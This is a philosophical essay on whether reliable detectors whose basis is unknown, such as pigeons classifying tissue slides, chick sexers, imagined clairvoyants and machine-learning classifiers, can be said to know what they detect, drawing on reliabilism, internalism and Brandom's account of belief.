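# Reliable Without Knowing How: Whether a System Knows What It Detects When the Basis of Its Detection Is Unknown

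## The question and the ideas it needs

Some people, animals and machines sort things correctly even though neither they nor anyone watching can say which feature guides the sorting. Identifying that feature takes experiments, but whether the sorter knows what it reports is a question for epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge.

Pigeons are a plain example. In *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers*, Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) showed four pigeons microscope images of human breast tissue, half benign and half malignant, and gave a bird food when it pecked the correct one of two coloured buttons. The birds' accuracy rose from 50%, which is chance, to 85% after 15 days. To check whether the birds had just memorised the images, the researchers mixed in new ones and gave food for either answer to those, which kept the birds from learning during the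 test. The pigeons got 87% of the familiar images right and 85% of the new ones. Memorising was a real possibility, because other pigeons that trained for almost 12 weeks on X-ray images of breast lumps scored 71% on the practised images and 50% on new ones on the first day of testing.

A pigeon cannot report what it looks for in a tissue slide, and the researchers could not say what it was either. They wrote that the field was still a long way from knowing precisely how pigeons tell such complex images apart. They suspected that the birds used colour and brightness, because the malignant samples tended to be darker, so they trained four more birds on images with a single hue and evened-out brightness. These birds also learned, but they did worse on new images than the birds trained with colour. Shape or texture is therefore enough for a pigeon to learn from. It is still unknown whether the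 first four birds used shape or texture, colour, or some mixture.

### Two questions

We can ask what the pigeon is responding to, and whether it knows that the tissue is malignant. Answering one question does not settle the other. If an experimenter proved that the birds respond to how tightly the cells crowd together, a philosopher could still ask whether they know anything about cancer. Another philosopher might accept that the birds know the tissue is malignant before anyone has found out what they respond to.

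This report uses three terms to keep the questions separate. The *target* is the property that the system's output names, here malignancy. The *cue* is the property of the input that the system responds to, which may be the target, a part of it, or something that merely accompanies it. The *discriminating basis* is the cue or cues plus the process that uses them, so for a pigeon it includes the processing that leads from seeing the image to pecking. Experimenters mostly look for cues with *degradation tests*, which alter the input or the setting and infer the cue from how performance changes. When Levenson and colleagues compressed the single-hue images to 7% and then 4% of their original file size, accuracy fell from 94% to 79% and then 73%. The birds were using something that compression damages, but this rules out few possible cues. The benign image that gave them the most trouble had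 densely packed cells, and one of the malignant images they got wrong had unusually few. These errors are consistent with cell density being a cue, but the researchers noticed the pattern afterwards and in only a handful of images.

A claim that the basis is unknown must also specify who doesn't know it. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, on which a system is opaque relative to an agent at a time if the agent does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik takes these to be the steps or states that the agent could cite to explain what the system does. A system is therefore opaque only relative to some agent. A thermostat doesn't know how it works, but the engineer who built it does. A card cheat who reads faint marks on the backs of the cards knows his own basis, while the other players notice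 only that he guesses too well. In the pigeon case, neither the pigeons nor the observers know the basis. A good experiment could reveal it to the observers without the pigeons learning it.

### Knowledge, and why a lucky guess falls short

The question is about knowing *that* something is so, rather than knowing how to do something, as a pigeon knows how to peck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* sets out the traditional analysis, on which a subject S knows that p if and only if p is true, S believes that p, and S is justified in believing that p.

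Truth is the least controversial of these, since people do not know things they are wrong about. Belief is a little more controversial. In an example by the philosopher Colin Radford, Albert takes a history quiz, thinks he is guessing, and correctly answers that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603. He gets most of the other answers right too. Radford held that Albert knows the date, because he once learned it, but does not believe it. His critics reply that Albert either tacitly believes it or does not know it. Albert has a good record but no confidence in his answers, a combination that an unexplained ability can easily produce.

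Requiring justification for knowledge is meant to exclude luck. If William flips a coin, feels sure for no particular reason that it will land tails, and turns out to be right, his belief was true but he did not know. The usual reason, given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism*, is that a guesser might just as easily have guessed the opposite. The idea goes back to Plato's *Meno*, quoted in the Rebus Community's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, where Socrates holds that a correct opinion becomes knowledge only when the person can also explain why it is true. He compares the explanation to a tether.

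However, a justified belief can still be true by luck. The Indian philosopher Dharmottara, writing around 770, described thirsty travellers who see a mirage, walk to the spot, and happen to find real water there under a rock. They had good grounds for believing there was water there, and they were right, but their belief was not knowledge. Edmund Gettier made such cases famous in 1963, and much of the later theory of knowledge is an attempt to say what the travellers lacked.

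*Reliabilism* is the view that a true belief can be knowledge because a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can give reasons for it. Its best-known form comes from Alvin Goldman's 1979 paper "What Is Justified Belief?", which proposed it as a theory of justification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), Goldman required a process that yields a high proportion of true beliefs, but left the threshold vague, well above one half and not necessarily 1. Ordinary perception meets this standard, unlike guesswork. The proportion depends on the *reference class*, the range of situations over which one counts successes and failures. David Armstrong, another early reliabilist, compared a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature. Fred Dretske wanted a theory that would let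 a frog or a dog know things, and he asked what an animal with a perfectly reliable way of forming beliefs would gain from also having a justification for thinking it reliable.

*Internalism* is the view that knowledge or justification requires reasons the believer can identify by reflection. If someone believes it is raining because people are coming in with wet umbrellas, she can cite the umbrellas, and an internalist counts that in her favour. Someone who simply finds himself convinced has no such reason to cite, even if he is right. Philosophers also use the word for a looser view, on which justification depends only on the believer's inner states, whether or not the believer can identify them by reflection. On this view, a distinctive look might count as evidence even if the person cannot put it into words. Internalists who require reasons face the old difficulty that each reason seems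 to need another to support it.

Two further conditions concern what would have happened had things been different. A belief is *sensitive* if the person would not have held it had it been false. Someone who sees the cat on the mat has a sensitive belief, because if the cat had been elsewhere, she would have seen an empty mat. Dharmottara's travellers fail this test, because the mirage would have convinced them even if there had been no water. Robert Nozick made sensitivity a requirement for knowledge in 1981. A belief is *safe* if, formed in the same way, it could not easily have been false. The standard example of an unsafe belief is that of Henry, who drives through a county full of painted barn fronts and happens to point at the one real barn. His belief that it is a barn is true, but he would have been wrong at almost any other moment. Henry is also a problem for simple reliabilism,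 which would count his belief as knowledge because his eyesight is reliable by any normal standard.

A belief can be safe without being sensitive. A man's belief that no demon is deceiving him about the world is not sensitive, because he would still hold it if a demon were deceiving him. But it is safe if such a demon was never a real prospect. Most epistemologists now reject sensitivity, partly because it implies that a man can know he has hands without knowing that he is not a handless victim of the demon. Safety is more popular, but the phrase "could not easily" in its definition is vague. Timothy Williamson, who defends safety, concedes that we may have to decide whether someone knows something before we can decide whether their belief was safe.

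### What a learned classifier is

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to a category. In a *learned* classifier, nobody writes the rule for assigning them. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe the usual procedure for neural networks. Developers collect examples, each pairing an input $x_i$, such as an image, with its correct label $y_i$. They choose an architecture, which fixes the general form of a mathematical function $f_w$. This function consists of layers of simple units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a threshold-like function. The architecture leaves open the values of the weights $w$, which are called the *parameters*.

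Training fills them in. A loss function $L$ measures how far an output is from the correct label; in the simplest version the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The aim is to find weights that make the average loss over the $n$ training examples as small as possible:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_w(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The common method is gradient descent, which starts from some initial weights and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that lowers the loss. It needs a loss that changes smoothly, so in practice developers replace a loss that can only be 0 or 1 with a smoother one. They then try the trained system on a *test set*, examples they kept out of training. They usually put it to use if it does well, and otherwise change the settings and train again.

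Nobody specifies a cue at any point. The developers pick the architecture, the learning algorithm and the data, but as Zednik points out, they do not typically decide the final parameter values. Any regularity in the training images that lowers the loss may end up in the weights, whether or not a doctor would recognise it. That includes a *shortcut*, a cue that goes with the target in the training data but not in general.

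Unlike the pigeon's brain, the network can be inspected completely, and its developers can print out every weight. But the weights interact in ways that make it nearly impossible to follow how a given input becomes a given output. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) distinguishes the training procedure, which beginners in machine learning often have to program themselves, from the trained network, whose workings nobody can survey. Stein and Raidl call our ignorance of which real-world patterns a trained network encodes "prediction opacity", and they argue that even people with full access to the course of training understand it poorly. There may also be no word for the cue a network uses. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) raises the possibility that the quantities a network constructs have no clear meaning for scientists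 in the field.

### Accuracy, AUC and external validation

*Accuracy* is the share of cases a classifier gets right. Many classifiers first produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the score counts as a "yes". Suppose a model scores five tissue slides for malignancy. The two malignant slides get 0.9 and 0.4, and the three benign ones get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With the threshold at 0.5, the model misses one cancer and raises one false alarm, so its accuracy is three out of five, or 60%. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 raises its accuracy to 80%, even though the model and its scores are the same.

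*AUC*, short for "area under the curve", does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The example has six pairs of one malignant and one benign slide. The malignant slide with a score of 0.9 scores above all three benign slides, and the one with 0.4 scores above two of them. The classifier therefore ranks five of the six pairs correctly, which gives an AUC of 0.83. AUC is also harder to inflate than accuracy. If 99 of 100 slides are benign, a program that gives every slide the same low score and always outputs "benign" has an accuracy of 99%. Its AUC is only 0.5, because ties count as half.

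AUC is easily confused with accuracy. Levenson and colleagues pooled the responses of four pigeons by counting how many of them pecked "malignant" for each of 48 images. The single birds had AUCs between 0.73 and 0.85, and the pooled count had an AUC of 0.99. In their discussion, they call this a group accuracy of 99%, but 48 pooled verdicts cannot give that figure, because 47 correct is about 98% and 48 correct is 100%. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, makes a similar mistake about a network that two computer scientists built in 2016 to pick out criminals from their ID photos. He takes its AUC of 0.954 to mean that it classified faces correctly about 95% of the time.

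Both measures describe performance on a particular set of cases. *External validation* means testing a model on data from a place or population it was not trained on. Suppose the five-slide model is used at a second hospital, where two malignant slides get 0.7 and 0.2 and three benign ones get 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. Only three of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.5. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) says that models that excel in training can fail in use because the data change over time or because the model relies on confounding information (a shortcut). An ordinary test set often reveals neither problem, because it usually comes from the same source as the training data. The pigeons' new tissue slides came from the same medical centre as the old ones, so the birds' 85% is a test-set result, not external validation.

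### The machine's knowledge and the user's

A pathologist who relied on the pigeons would have her own beliefs, and whether she knows that a slide is malignant is a separate question from whether the pigeons know it. She can have reasons that they lack, such as their record on new slides, which she has seen and can cite. An internalist might therefore accept that she knows but deny that the pigeons do.

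Durán writes about a person in her position, with an algorithm in place of the birds. He contrasts two ways to justify believing an algorithm's output. On the first, transparency, someone shows how the algorithm reached the output, and the user has reason to think that it did reach it that way. On the second, *computational reliabilism*, which Durán defends, the user is justified if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it gives true outputs most of the time. The evidence for reliability comes from technical tests, established scientific practice and the scrutiny of a research community. He calls the first view internalist, by which he means internal to the algorithm rather than to the believer's mind. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) puts the second view slightly differently, requiring that the system be *demonstrably* reliable. That is a stronger demand, since an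 algorithm could be reliable before anyone could show it.

There is less agreement about the machine itself. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, note that some scholars deny that AI systems have justified beliefs in the way humans do. They set the dispute aside, but add in a footnote citing Goldman that a system can yield justified outputs without understanding so long as it reliably tracks the truth. Goldman's theory was about beliefs, though, and an output is not obviously a belief. *The Polite Liar* (2025) denies that language models, the programs behind chatbots, have beliefs, and assesses their outputs as claims instead. If a chatbot without access to the tracking data tells a customer that a package will arrive on Tuesday, the claim is unjustified whether or not the program believes it.

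A user may also want to learn from the machine *why* a slide is malignant, and a good record may not be enough for that. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) describes two models whose outputs match a phenomenon equally well, though only one shares the phenomenon's inner structure. A scientist who happens to receive that model, along with a correct explanation of how it works, forms a true belief about the phenomenon. With the other model, she would have had equally good reason to form a false belief, so the paper concludes that her belief is true by luck and is not knowledge.

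## Chick sexers: the standard example and what is known about it

Male chicks are useless to an egg producer, and on the day they hatch they look just like females. Large hatcheries therefore employ chick sexers, who look at each bird's rear end and sort the males from the females. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, reports that in many cases experts claim to have no idea how they decide and just "see" that a chick is male or female.

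Philosophers like the example because the sexer is nearly always right yet can give no reason for his judgments. Robert Brandom told a different version in "Insights and Blindspots of Reliabilism", a 1998 paper on how far reliability can stand in for reasons. His sexers think they tell the chicks apart by sight but do it by smell, so the reason they would give is wrong. In another common version, the sexer grew up around chickens, picked up the skill without trying, and wrongly supposes that he relies on sight and touch.

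Brandom introduces the part about smell with "as I hear the story", and no study seems to support it. Horsey never mentions smell. Neither does *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar 1987), which reports an experiment that suggests chick sexers rely on sight.

### How hatcheries sex chicks

For thousands of years, poultry farmers could not tell the sex of chicks until adult feathers began to show at five or six weeks. In the 1920s, people in Japan found a visible difference in day-old chicks inside the vent, the opening under the tail, and the Zen-Nippon Chick Sexing School began teaching it in two-year courses. By 1934 the school had trained over 1,400 sexers, according to Pacific Standard's *The Lucrative Art of Chicken Sexing* (2017). In 1935, a Japanese visitor to North America sorted 1,400 chicks in an hour in front of a class, with 98% accuracy. The best performance previously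 seen in the United States was about 400 an hour with 85% accuracy.

This history counts against the smell theory, because farmers could always smell their chicks but couldn't sex them until someone showed them where to look. It doesn't rule out smell, though, because the Japanese method also opens the vent, which might release an odour that farmers hadn't encountered before.

Biederman and Shiffrar watched Heimer Carlson, a Californian who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, use the method. He held the chick in one hand, squeezed out its droppings, and pressed the vent open with his thumbs and a forefinger. This exposed a bump about the size of a pinhead, which sexers call the bead. He looked at it for about half a second, under magnification and a 200-watt bulb.

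The two psychologists also interviewed five professionals, who had worked full time for an average of 24 years. They said they had taken between six weeks and three and a half months to reach 95% accuracy, and that at their best they averaged 99.4% at 960 birds an hour. The sexers might have exaggerated these figures, but hatcheries kept careful records because they paid for each correctly sexed bird. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each correct bird and charged 35 cents for each error, so a sexer whose accuracy fell below about 97% would have lost money.

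These sexers could give some account of their method. They said that they looked for the bead and matched each bird to one of many "types", though one put the number of types at 45 for each sex and another had heard that there were over a thousand. The most quoted evidence that sexers don't know how they do it is the remark "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel". Horsey takes it from R. D. Martin, a sexer who wrote a book about the trade and attributed the remark to a former colleague. Martin himself claimed that at 800 to 1,200 birds an hour, intuition plays a part in many decisions. The colleague was presumably talking about a bird with no visible bead. If so, the remark is about a hard case, and it doesn't show that sexers are unaware of what they rely on in ordinary cases.

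### The one-minute lesson

Biederman had puzzled over a printed figure of 18 chick vents, on and off, for almost twenty years without seeing how the males differed from the females. He and Shiffrar asked Carlson to circle the important part of each picture. Once they knew where to look, they noticed that the male bead bulges outward, while the female bead is flat or hollow. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch of the difference. Some sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy".

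To test whether this difference could explain the experts' skill, they recruited 36 students and faculty members with no experience of chick sexing at two universities. Everyone sorted the 18 pictures, knowing that half were male, and nobody learned which answers were right. The participants at one university then spent about a minute reading a sheet of instructions. They were to find the two large lobes near the bottom of the picture and look at the swelling between their ends or just above. A swelling that was round like a ball or a watermelon meant a male, and one that was flat or pointed like an upside-down pine tree meant a female. They then sorted the same pictures in a new order. The participants at the other university sorted them again without the sheet.

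| Group | Correct on the 18 pictures | Weighted by how common each type is |
|---|---|---|
| Novices before the instructions | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after the instructions | 84% | 89.8% |
| Five professional sexers | 72% | 84.1% |

The novices who never saw the sheet went from 59.0% to 54.1%, so practice alone did not produce the gain. The paper's figures are slightly inconsistent. It reports that half of the 36 went without instructions but gives results for 16 of them, and it later gives the novices' first score as 62%.

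The novices beat people with decades of experience partly because the pictures came from articles of 1940 and 1941 meant to illustrate rare and difficult types. The professionals never misjudged the most common types, so their score rises when each picture is weighted by how often its type occurs. Biederman and Shiffrar guess that the rest of the shortfall came from working with still pictures. With a live chick, a sexer can vary the pressure and watch the bead change shape. They also doubt that their novices could have matched the professionals in a hatchery, where the work requires manual skill as well.

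The pattern of errors is more informative than the scores. Biederman and Shiffrar measured how closely the novices and professionals matched in which pictures they found easy or hard, using a correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. It rose from 0.21 before the novices received the instructions to 0.82 after. The instructed novices' errors resembled the professionals' errors more than they resembled the novices' own errors from a minute earlier (a correlation of 0.63).

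Teaching a cue to new people shows that the cue is enough for the task, but the experts might have been using another one. The matching errors make that less likely, and so does one picture in particular. It shows a female whose hollow bead looks like a bulge from the camera's angle, and all five professionals called it a male. This is close to a *conflict test*, in which two candidate cues point to different answers and the experimenter sees which one the subject follows. If the experts had been relying on some other sign of sex in the picture, at least one would probably have got it right, though this evidence comes from only one picture and five experts.

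The experiment also bears on Brandom's story, because it used photographs, which carry no smell. That makes it a *removal test* for smell, meaning a test that takes away a candidate cue and leaves the subject unchanged. The professionals still scored 84% on the weighted measure, so they can sex most chicks by sight alone. They do better than that at work, but the photographs also removed touch, colour and movement, and the loss of any of these, or of smell, could account for the difference. Blocking sexers' noses while they work would be a cleaner test, but nobody seems to have published one.

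Shape can't be the whole basis either. Biederman and Shiffrar think that sexers do match types when the bead's shape is unclear, using details that matter only for that type. This would explain why the professionals took two to six years to reach their peak, since a sexer may wait a long time to see a rare type. Part of the basis therefore remains unidentified, but it concerns a minority of birds.

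### A single impression made of separate cues

When a sexer "just sees" a male, it feels like one impression. To explain this, Horsey considers whether the mind takes in the whole pattern at once or uses separate features in a way the person cannot observe. He thinks the second is right, mainly because of research on reading.

Practised readers feel that they recognise whole words at a glance, but their errors show that this description leaves something out. In experiments that Van Orden and his colleagues published in 1987 and 1988, people heard a question such as "Is it a flower?" and then saw a word. They often said yes to "rows", which sounds like "rose", so they must have turned the letters into sounds on the way to the meaning without being aware of it. These errors don't settle whether the overall look of a word also plays a part.

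Horsey also tells a story about birdwatchers, who identify distant birds by their "jizz", an overall look that they can't break down into features. A group of them once spotted a wading bird with a jizz that nobody recognised. When the bird came closer, they saw that it was a very common species that had lost its tail. This accidental removal test suggests that the tail had been contributing to the overall look.

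A process that uses separate cues can still be quick. Horsey borrows a model from the psychologist Patricia Berretty and her colleagues, in which an animal checks one cue at a time in a fixed order. Each cue rules out some categories, and the animal stops when only one category is left. A rabbit that sees a bird overhead needs only to tell whether it is a predator, and one or two cues may be enough. Horsey has no evidence that chick sexers work this way, so the model is only a possible explanation of what they do.

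On Horsey's view, the only unusual thing about chick sexing is how hard it is to learn. People recognise chairs and tigers quickly and accurately, and they can't observe how they do that either. They learn it without lessons because their attention goes to the useful features by itself. Nothing draws attention to a pinhead-sized bump inside a chick, so a learner needs someone to point it out, or a great deal of careful looking. After that, unconscious learning can take over. This fits the one-minute lesson, which worked largely by telling people where to look. (Researchers have since trained doctors to tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina.)

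Horsey's comparison makes it hard to deny that sexers know a chick's sex. If a sexer had to be able to say how he tells in order to know that a chick is male, then hardly anyone would know that a chair is a chair. People can list the parts of a chair when asked, but the reading experiments give reason to doubt that the list describes what they used to recognize it.

### Whether a mistake about the basis spoils the knowledge

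Brandom's sexers may be fictional, but they raise a question that the real ones don't. Suppose a chick's smell leads one of them to believe, correctly, that it is male, but he would say that he could see it was male. Does he know that it is male?

A reliabilist says the sexer knows the chick's sex, even though he mistakenly believes he tells it by sight. His sense of smell produced his belief about the chick and gives him true beliefs nearly every time, and his mistake about how he does it had no influence on his judgment. Similarly, many readers think they take in words whole and are at least partly wrong, but nobody concludes that they don't know what is written on the page.

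The false theory could still make the sexer wrong about when to trust himself. If he caught a heavy cold, he would be guessing, but he would go on sorting with full confidence because his eyes would be fine. A reliabilist then has to decide whether the days with colds belong in the reference class. If they are rare, the decision hardly matters, since the sexer's overall record stays high either way.

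It would be worse if a false theory affected the verdicts themselves. When a tray contained far more of one sex than the other, all five of Biederman and Shiffrar's professional sexers were tempted by the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken idea that the remaining birds must even things out. They said they resisted it and re-sorted the whole tray if they had doubts. If a sexer gave in, the fallacy would become part of the process that produced his beliefs and make that process less reliable.

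Internalists are likely to say that Brandom's sexer does not know that a chick is male. He would say he believes it because the chick looks male, but its look is not why he believes it, and he could not find the real basis by reflection. The looser kind of internalism requires only suitable inner states, so the answer depends on whether he consciously smells anything. If he does, the smell might count as evidence even though he misdescribes it.

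But he may also be able to cite his own record, as a pathologist could cite the pigeons'. If he remembers that the hatchery has checked thousands of his verdicts and found almost all correct, he doesn't need a view about which sense he uses. Real sexers can usually cite both their scores and the bead, so internalists have much less to object to in their case.

Ernest Sosa, a leading defender of *virtue epistemology*, tries to accommodate both answers. Virtue epistemology holds that knowledge comes from a person's intellectual abilities, or competences. Its central notion is the *apt* belief, which Kvanvig sums up in *Sosa's virtue epistemology* as one that is "true because competent". Henderson and Horgan (2013) explain in *Risk sensitive animal knowledge* that the competence has to be part of what causes the person to get it right. If the sexer with a cold guesses correctly, his belief is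 true but not apt.

Sosa calls apt belief *animal knowledge*. *Reflective knowledge* also requires the person to have a competent view of his own ability that lets him recognize it as reliable. Brandom's sexer has animal knowledge, because his beliefs are true thanks to his sense of smell, but he lacks reflective knowledge because he thinks he is relying on sight.

Hilary Kornblith, a persistent critic of this distinction, argues in *Sosa in perspective* (2009) that it cannot serve the purpose Sosa gives it. One of his objections is that we examine our beliefs to become more reliable, but reflection does not make us so. If that is right, it is hard to see why reflective knowledge would be the better kind. Carter and McKenna think Sosa can answer Kornblith's criticisms, though they call their defence of him qualified.

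The case of the sexer with a cold partly supports each side. If he knew that he worked by smell, he would stay at home until he recovered and so make fewer mistakes, which means a correct view of one's own ability can be worth having. However, he would have to learn that he worked by smell from an experiment, because reflection would never tell him.

Whether a chick sexer has reflective knowledge also depends on how detailed his view of his own reliability must be. Even Brandom's sexer could have it if all he needs is a well-founded belief that his verdicts are reliable, since the hatchery's records could support that belief. If he needs a correct belief about which ability produces his verdicts, he lacks reflective knowledge, and most people may lack it too when they recognize chairs or printed words.

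## The pottery expert, the clairvoyant and the implanted thermometer

Real chick sexers can usually cite their records and describe the bead, so they don't settle whether someone who is reliable but has no reasons at all knows. Philosophers have invented people who fit that description better. Robert Brandom thinks his invented expert knows things she cannot justify, while Laurence BonJour and Keith Lehrer each invented someone just as reliable who, in their view, does not know.

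### The pottery expert

Brandom's pottery expert appears in the same 1998 paper as his sexers who work by smell. She studies Central American pottery, and over the years she has become able to tell Toltec potsherds from Aztec ones just by looking. She can't name any feature that separates the two kinds, and she distrusts her impressions, so she confirms each classification with a microscope and chemical tests before she reports it. Her colleagues have followed her work for years and noticed that her first impressions are reliable, though not infallible.

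Suppose the pottery expert looks at a fragment, finds herself believing that it is Toltec, and turns out to be right. Brandom thinks her colleagues could reasonably say that she knew it was Toltec before she got out the microscope. He says the founding insight of reliabilism is that people can know something they cannot justify, even if they don't think of themselves as reliable.

One could object that she did not believe it. Someone who puts no weight on an impression may have only a hunch, like Albert, who got his quiz answers right while thinking he was guessing. Brandom stipulates that she does form a belief, but her caution makes that harder to accept.

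The example also gives the expert more evidence than it seems to. Her colleagues presumably learned that she was reliable by comparing her first impressions with the test results, and she was there every time. If she recalled those cases, she would have the same reason to trust her eye as they do. An internalist could say that she always had access to good reasons but had never considered them together.

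### The clairvoyant

In 1980 BonJour attacked *externalism*, the view that facts a person is unaware of, such as the reliability of the process behind a belief, can be enough to justify the belief or make it knowledge. Reliabilism is the best-known externalist theory.

BonJour began with easier cases. Samantha believes for no reason that she is clairvoyant, and through this power she believes that the President is in New York. News reports and television pictures show him in Washington, but they are part of an official hoax, and she is right. Samantha seems unreasonable, though a reliabilist can say that her only fault was ignoring the reports.

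Norman, the last character in the series, is a clairvoyant who is completely reliable about certain subjects under conditions that usually hold. He has no evidence either way about whether clairvoyance exists or whether he has it, so he has no reports to ignore. One day his power leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York.

BonJour concludes that Norman's belief about the President is not knowledge. If Norman thinks he is clairvoyant, he has no grounds for thinking so, and a groundless belief can't support another one. If he doesn't think he is clairvoyant, he has no idea where his belief about the President came from, and it is irrational of him to keep it. Either way, from Norman's own point of view, it is an accident that he is right.

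BonJour then supposes that Norman also believes the Attorney General is in Chicago, on ordinary evidence that is fairly good but too weak for knowledge. Norman must stake his life on either this belief or his belief about where the President is. The sensible choice is the belief about the Attorney General. But if reliabilism is right, Norman knows only where the President is, so he would be sensible to bet on the belief that isn't knowledge.

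I don't think a reliabilist needs to find this very troubling.

A student who has learned a date but lost her nerve would also be sensible to bet on something else. Whether a bet is sensible depends on what the bettor has reason to think she knows, and a reliabilist can agree that Norman has no reason to think he knows where the President is.

Other critics object to the view of rationality behind the example. Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, argues that BonJour's case against externalism relies on "a highly questionable conception of epistemic rationality and responsibility". Wallis, in *Internalism and Irrationality*, rejects the contrast between the believer's perspective and the psychological processes that produce the belief. He thinks the two are much harder to separate than BonJour assumes.

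Goldman accepted in 1986 that Norman's belief is unjustified, but for a different reason. If Norman really had such a power, he would have noticed himself having inexplicable beliefs that later checked out. He has noticed none, so he should conclude that he has no such power and drop the belief. On this view, Norman's mistake is to neglect good reasoning that was open to him. Oddly, this complaint does not apply to a simpler creature such as a pigeon, which presumably can't reason about its own record and so neglects nothing.

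A reliabilist can also accept that Norman's belief is unjustified and still say that he knows. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that some reliabilists leave justification out of their theory of knowledge altogether. According to *externalism and conditional reasons*, BonJour and Ernest Sosa set knowledge aside in their 2003 debate and argued about justification, with BonJour holding that nothing outside his conscious awareness could count as a reason for him. Someone who thinks that knowledge doesn't need reasons could accept this and still say that Norman knows.

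### The implanted thermometer

People may be reluctant to credit Norman with anything because clairvoyance does not exist. Lehrer's example instead uses a device that an engineer could imagine building. *Mr. True-Temp* (2006) reproduces the passage from Lehrer's 1990 book *Theory of Knowledge*. An experimental surgeon implants a "tempucomp" in a man's head. Its tip, no larger than the head of a pin, sits on his scalp and senses the temperature, and the device causes him to think of the temperature it records. Mr Truetemp does not know the device is there. He is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so obsessively, but he never checks a thermometer, and the device also makes him accept these thoughts without reflection. He thinks, correctly, that it is 104 degrees.

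Lehrer concludes that Truetemp does not know the temperature, because he has no idea whether his thoughts about it are reliable. *Lecture Notes, Lehrer's Theory of Knowledge, Chapter 2, Truth and Acceptance* (Mattey, 2002) traces Lehrer's account to a conception of knowledge as recognizing correct information. Truetemp has the correct information but cannot recognize it as correct.

Some virtue epistemologists agree with Lehrer that Truetemp doesn't know the temperature, but their reason is that the surgeon gave him his accuracy. If knowledge has to come from a person's own abilities, then the surgeon deserves the credit for that accuracy. This reasoning can't apply to all implants, since people who hear through a cochlear implant know what others say to them. But these people know they have the implant and have spent months learning to use it, whereas Truetemp has done nothing to make the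 device part of how he finds things out.

Readers' reactions to the case are also unstable. In 2008 Swain, Alexander and Weinberg found that people were more willing to say that Truetemp knows just after reading about a lucky guess, and less willing just after reading about a clear case of knowledge. Because these verdicts shift with the previous example, they are weak evidence for or against a theory.

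Lehrer had to stipulate that Truetemp never looks at a thermometer. If Truetemp looked at one a few dozen times, he would find that his thoughts about the temperature matched the readings. He would then have a reason to trust his next thought about the temperature, even though he still knew nothing about the device in his head.

### Super blindsight and Brandom's argument

Brandom argues that, in general, someone who knows that she is reliable can give her reliability as a reason for her belief. For example, she can say, "It's Toltec, because it strikes me as Toltec and I'm nearly always right about that." An internalist can accept this reason. The hard cases are therefore people who are reliable but do not believe that they are.

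Brandom compares them to people with blindsight, a condition that follows damage to the part of the brain that first processes vision. These patients say they see nothing in part of their visual field. When an experimenter presses them to guess where a light is, or which way a line is tilted, they do far better than chance. But they think they are guessing, so they don't seem to believe their answers. In *super blindsight*, an imaginary condition, the person is also convinced of the answer. According to *Traumatic Blocking and Brandom's Oversight* (Freedman, 2008), Brandom's view is that the super blindsighted person is reliable and deeply convinced, yet does not believe herself to be reliable.

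Brandom accepts that such people have knowledge but denies that their cases could be typical of knowledge. He imagines a community in which nobody regards anyone, themselves included, as reliable. When the pottery expert's colleagues trust her eye, they infer that a fragment is Toltec from her inclination to call it Toltec. Nobody in the imagined community could make such an inference. Their responses would match their surroundings, but they could not use those responses as premises.

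The argument's last step is that a response which plays no part in reasoning is not a belief. Iron rusts in wet surroundings and not in dry ones, so in a sense it sorts them. A trainer can teach a parrot to squawk "that's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as accurate as a person, but it has no idea that red things are coloured or that something red all over isn't green. For Brandom, having the concept of red consists in being able to make such inferences. The members of the imagined community could make none, so they would have no beliefs and therefore no knowledge.

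Brandom follows the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars in holding that observation has two components. *Centrality of Sellars Two Ply Account of Observation* describes the first as a reliable disposition to respond differently to different things. Humans share this disposition with parrots and artifacts, and could not know anything about the world without it. The second component distinguishes a person who observes that something is red from a parrot that merely responds to red. Brandom calls this the difference between sapience and sentience.

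The argument depends heavily on this account of belief. Animals live in something like the community Brandom imagines, since no dog regards another dog as a reliable witness. Anyone who thinks dogs have beliefs will therefore doubt that the people in his imagined community would lack them.

### Whether a classifier believes anything

Norman and Truetemp pass Brandom's test for belief. Norman can infer that the President is not in Washington, and Truetemp can infer that he should drink some water. A bare image classifier can label a tissue slide "malignant", but it can't infer that the patient needs treatment. If a hospital's software books a biopsy whenever the label appears, the label triggers the booking without being treated as a reason for it, just as cold triggers a thermostat to switch on a heater.

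On Brandom's view, then, the classifier fails the belief condition before anyone has to ask how reliable it is. Raising its accuracy from 85% to 100% would make no difference to whether it knows. The same goes for the pigeons, if they can't reason about cancer. The pathologist who relies on them can still know that a slide is malignant, because she can use their responses as premises. (Language models are a harder case, since they produce inferences as well as labels.)

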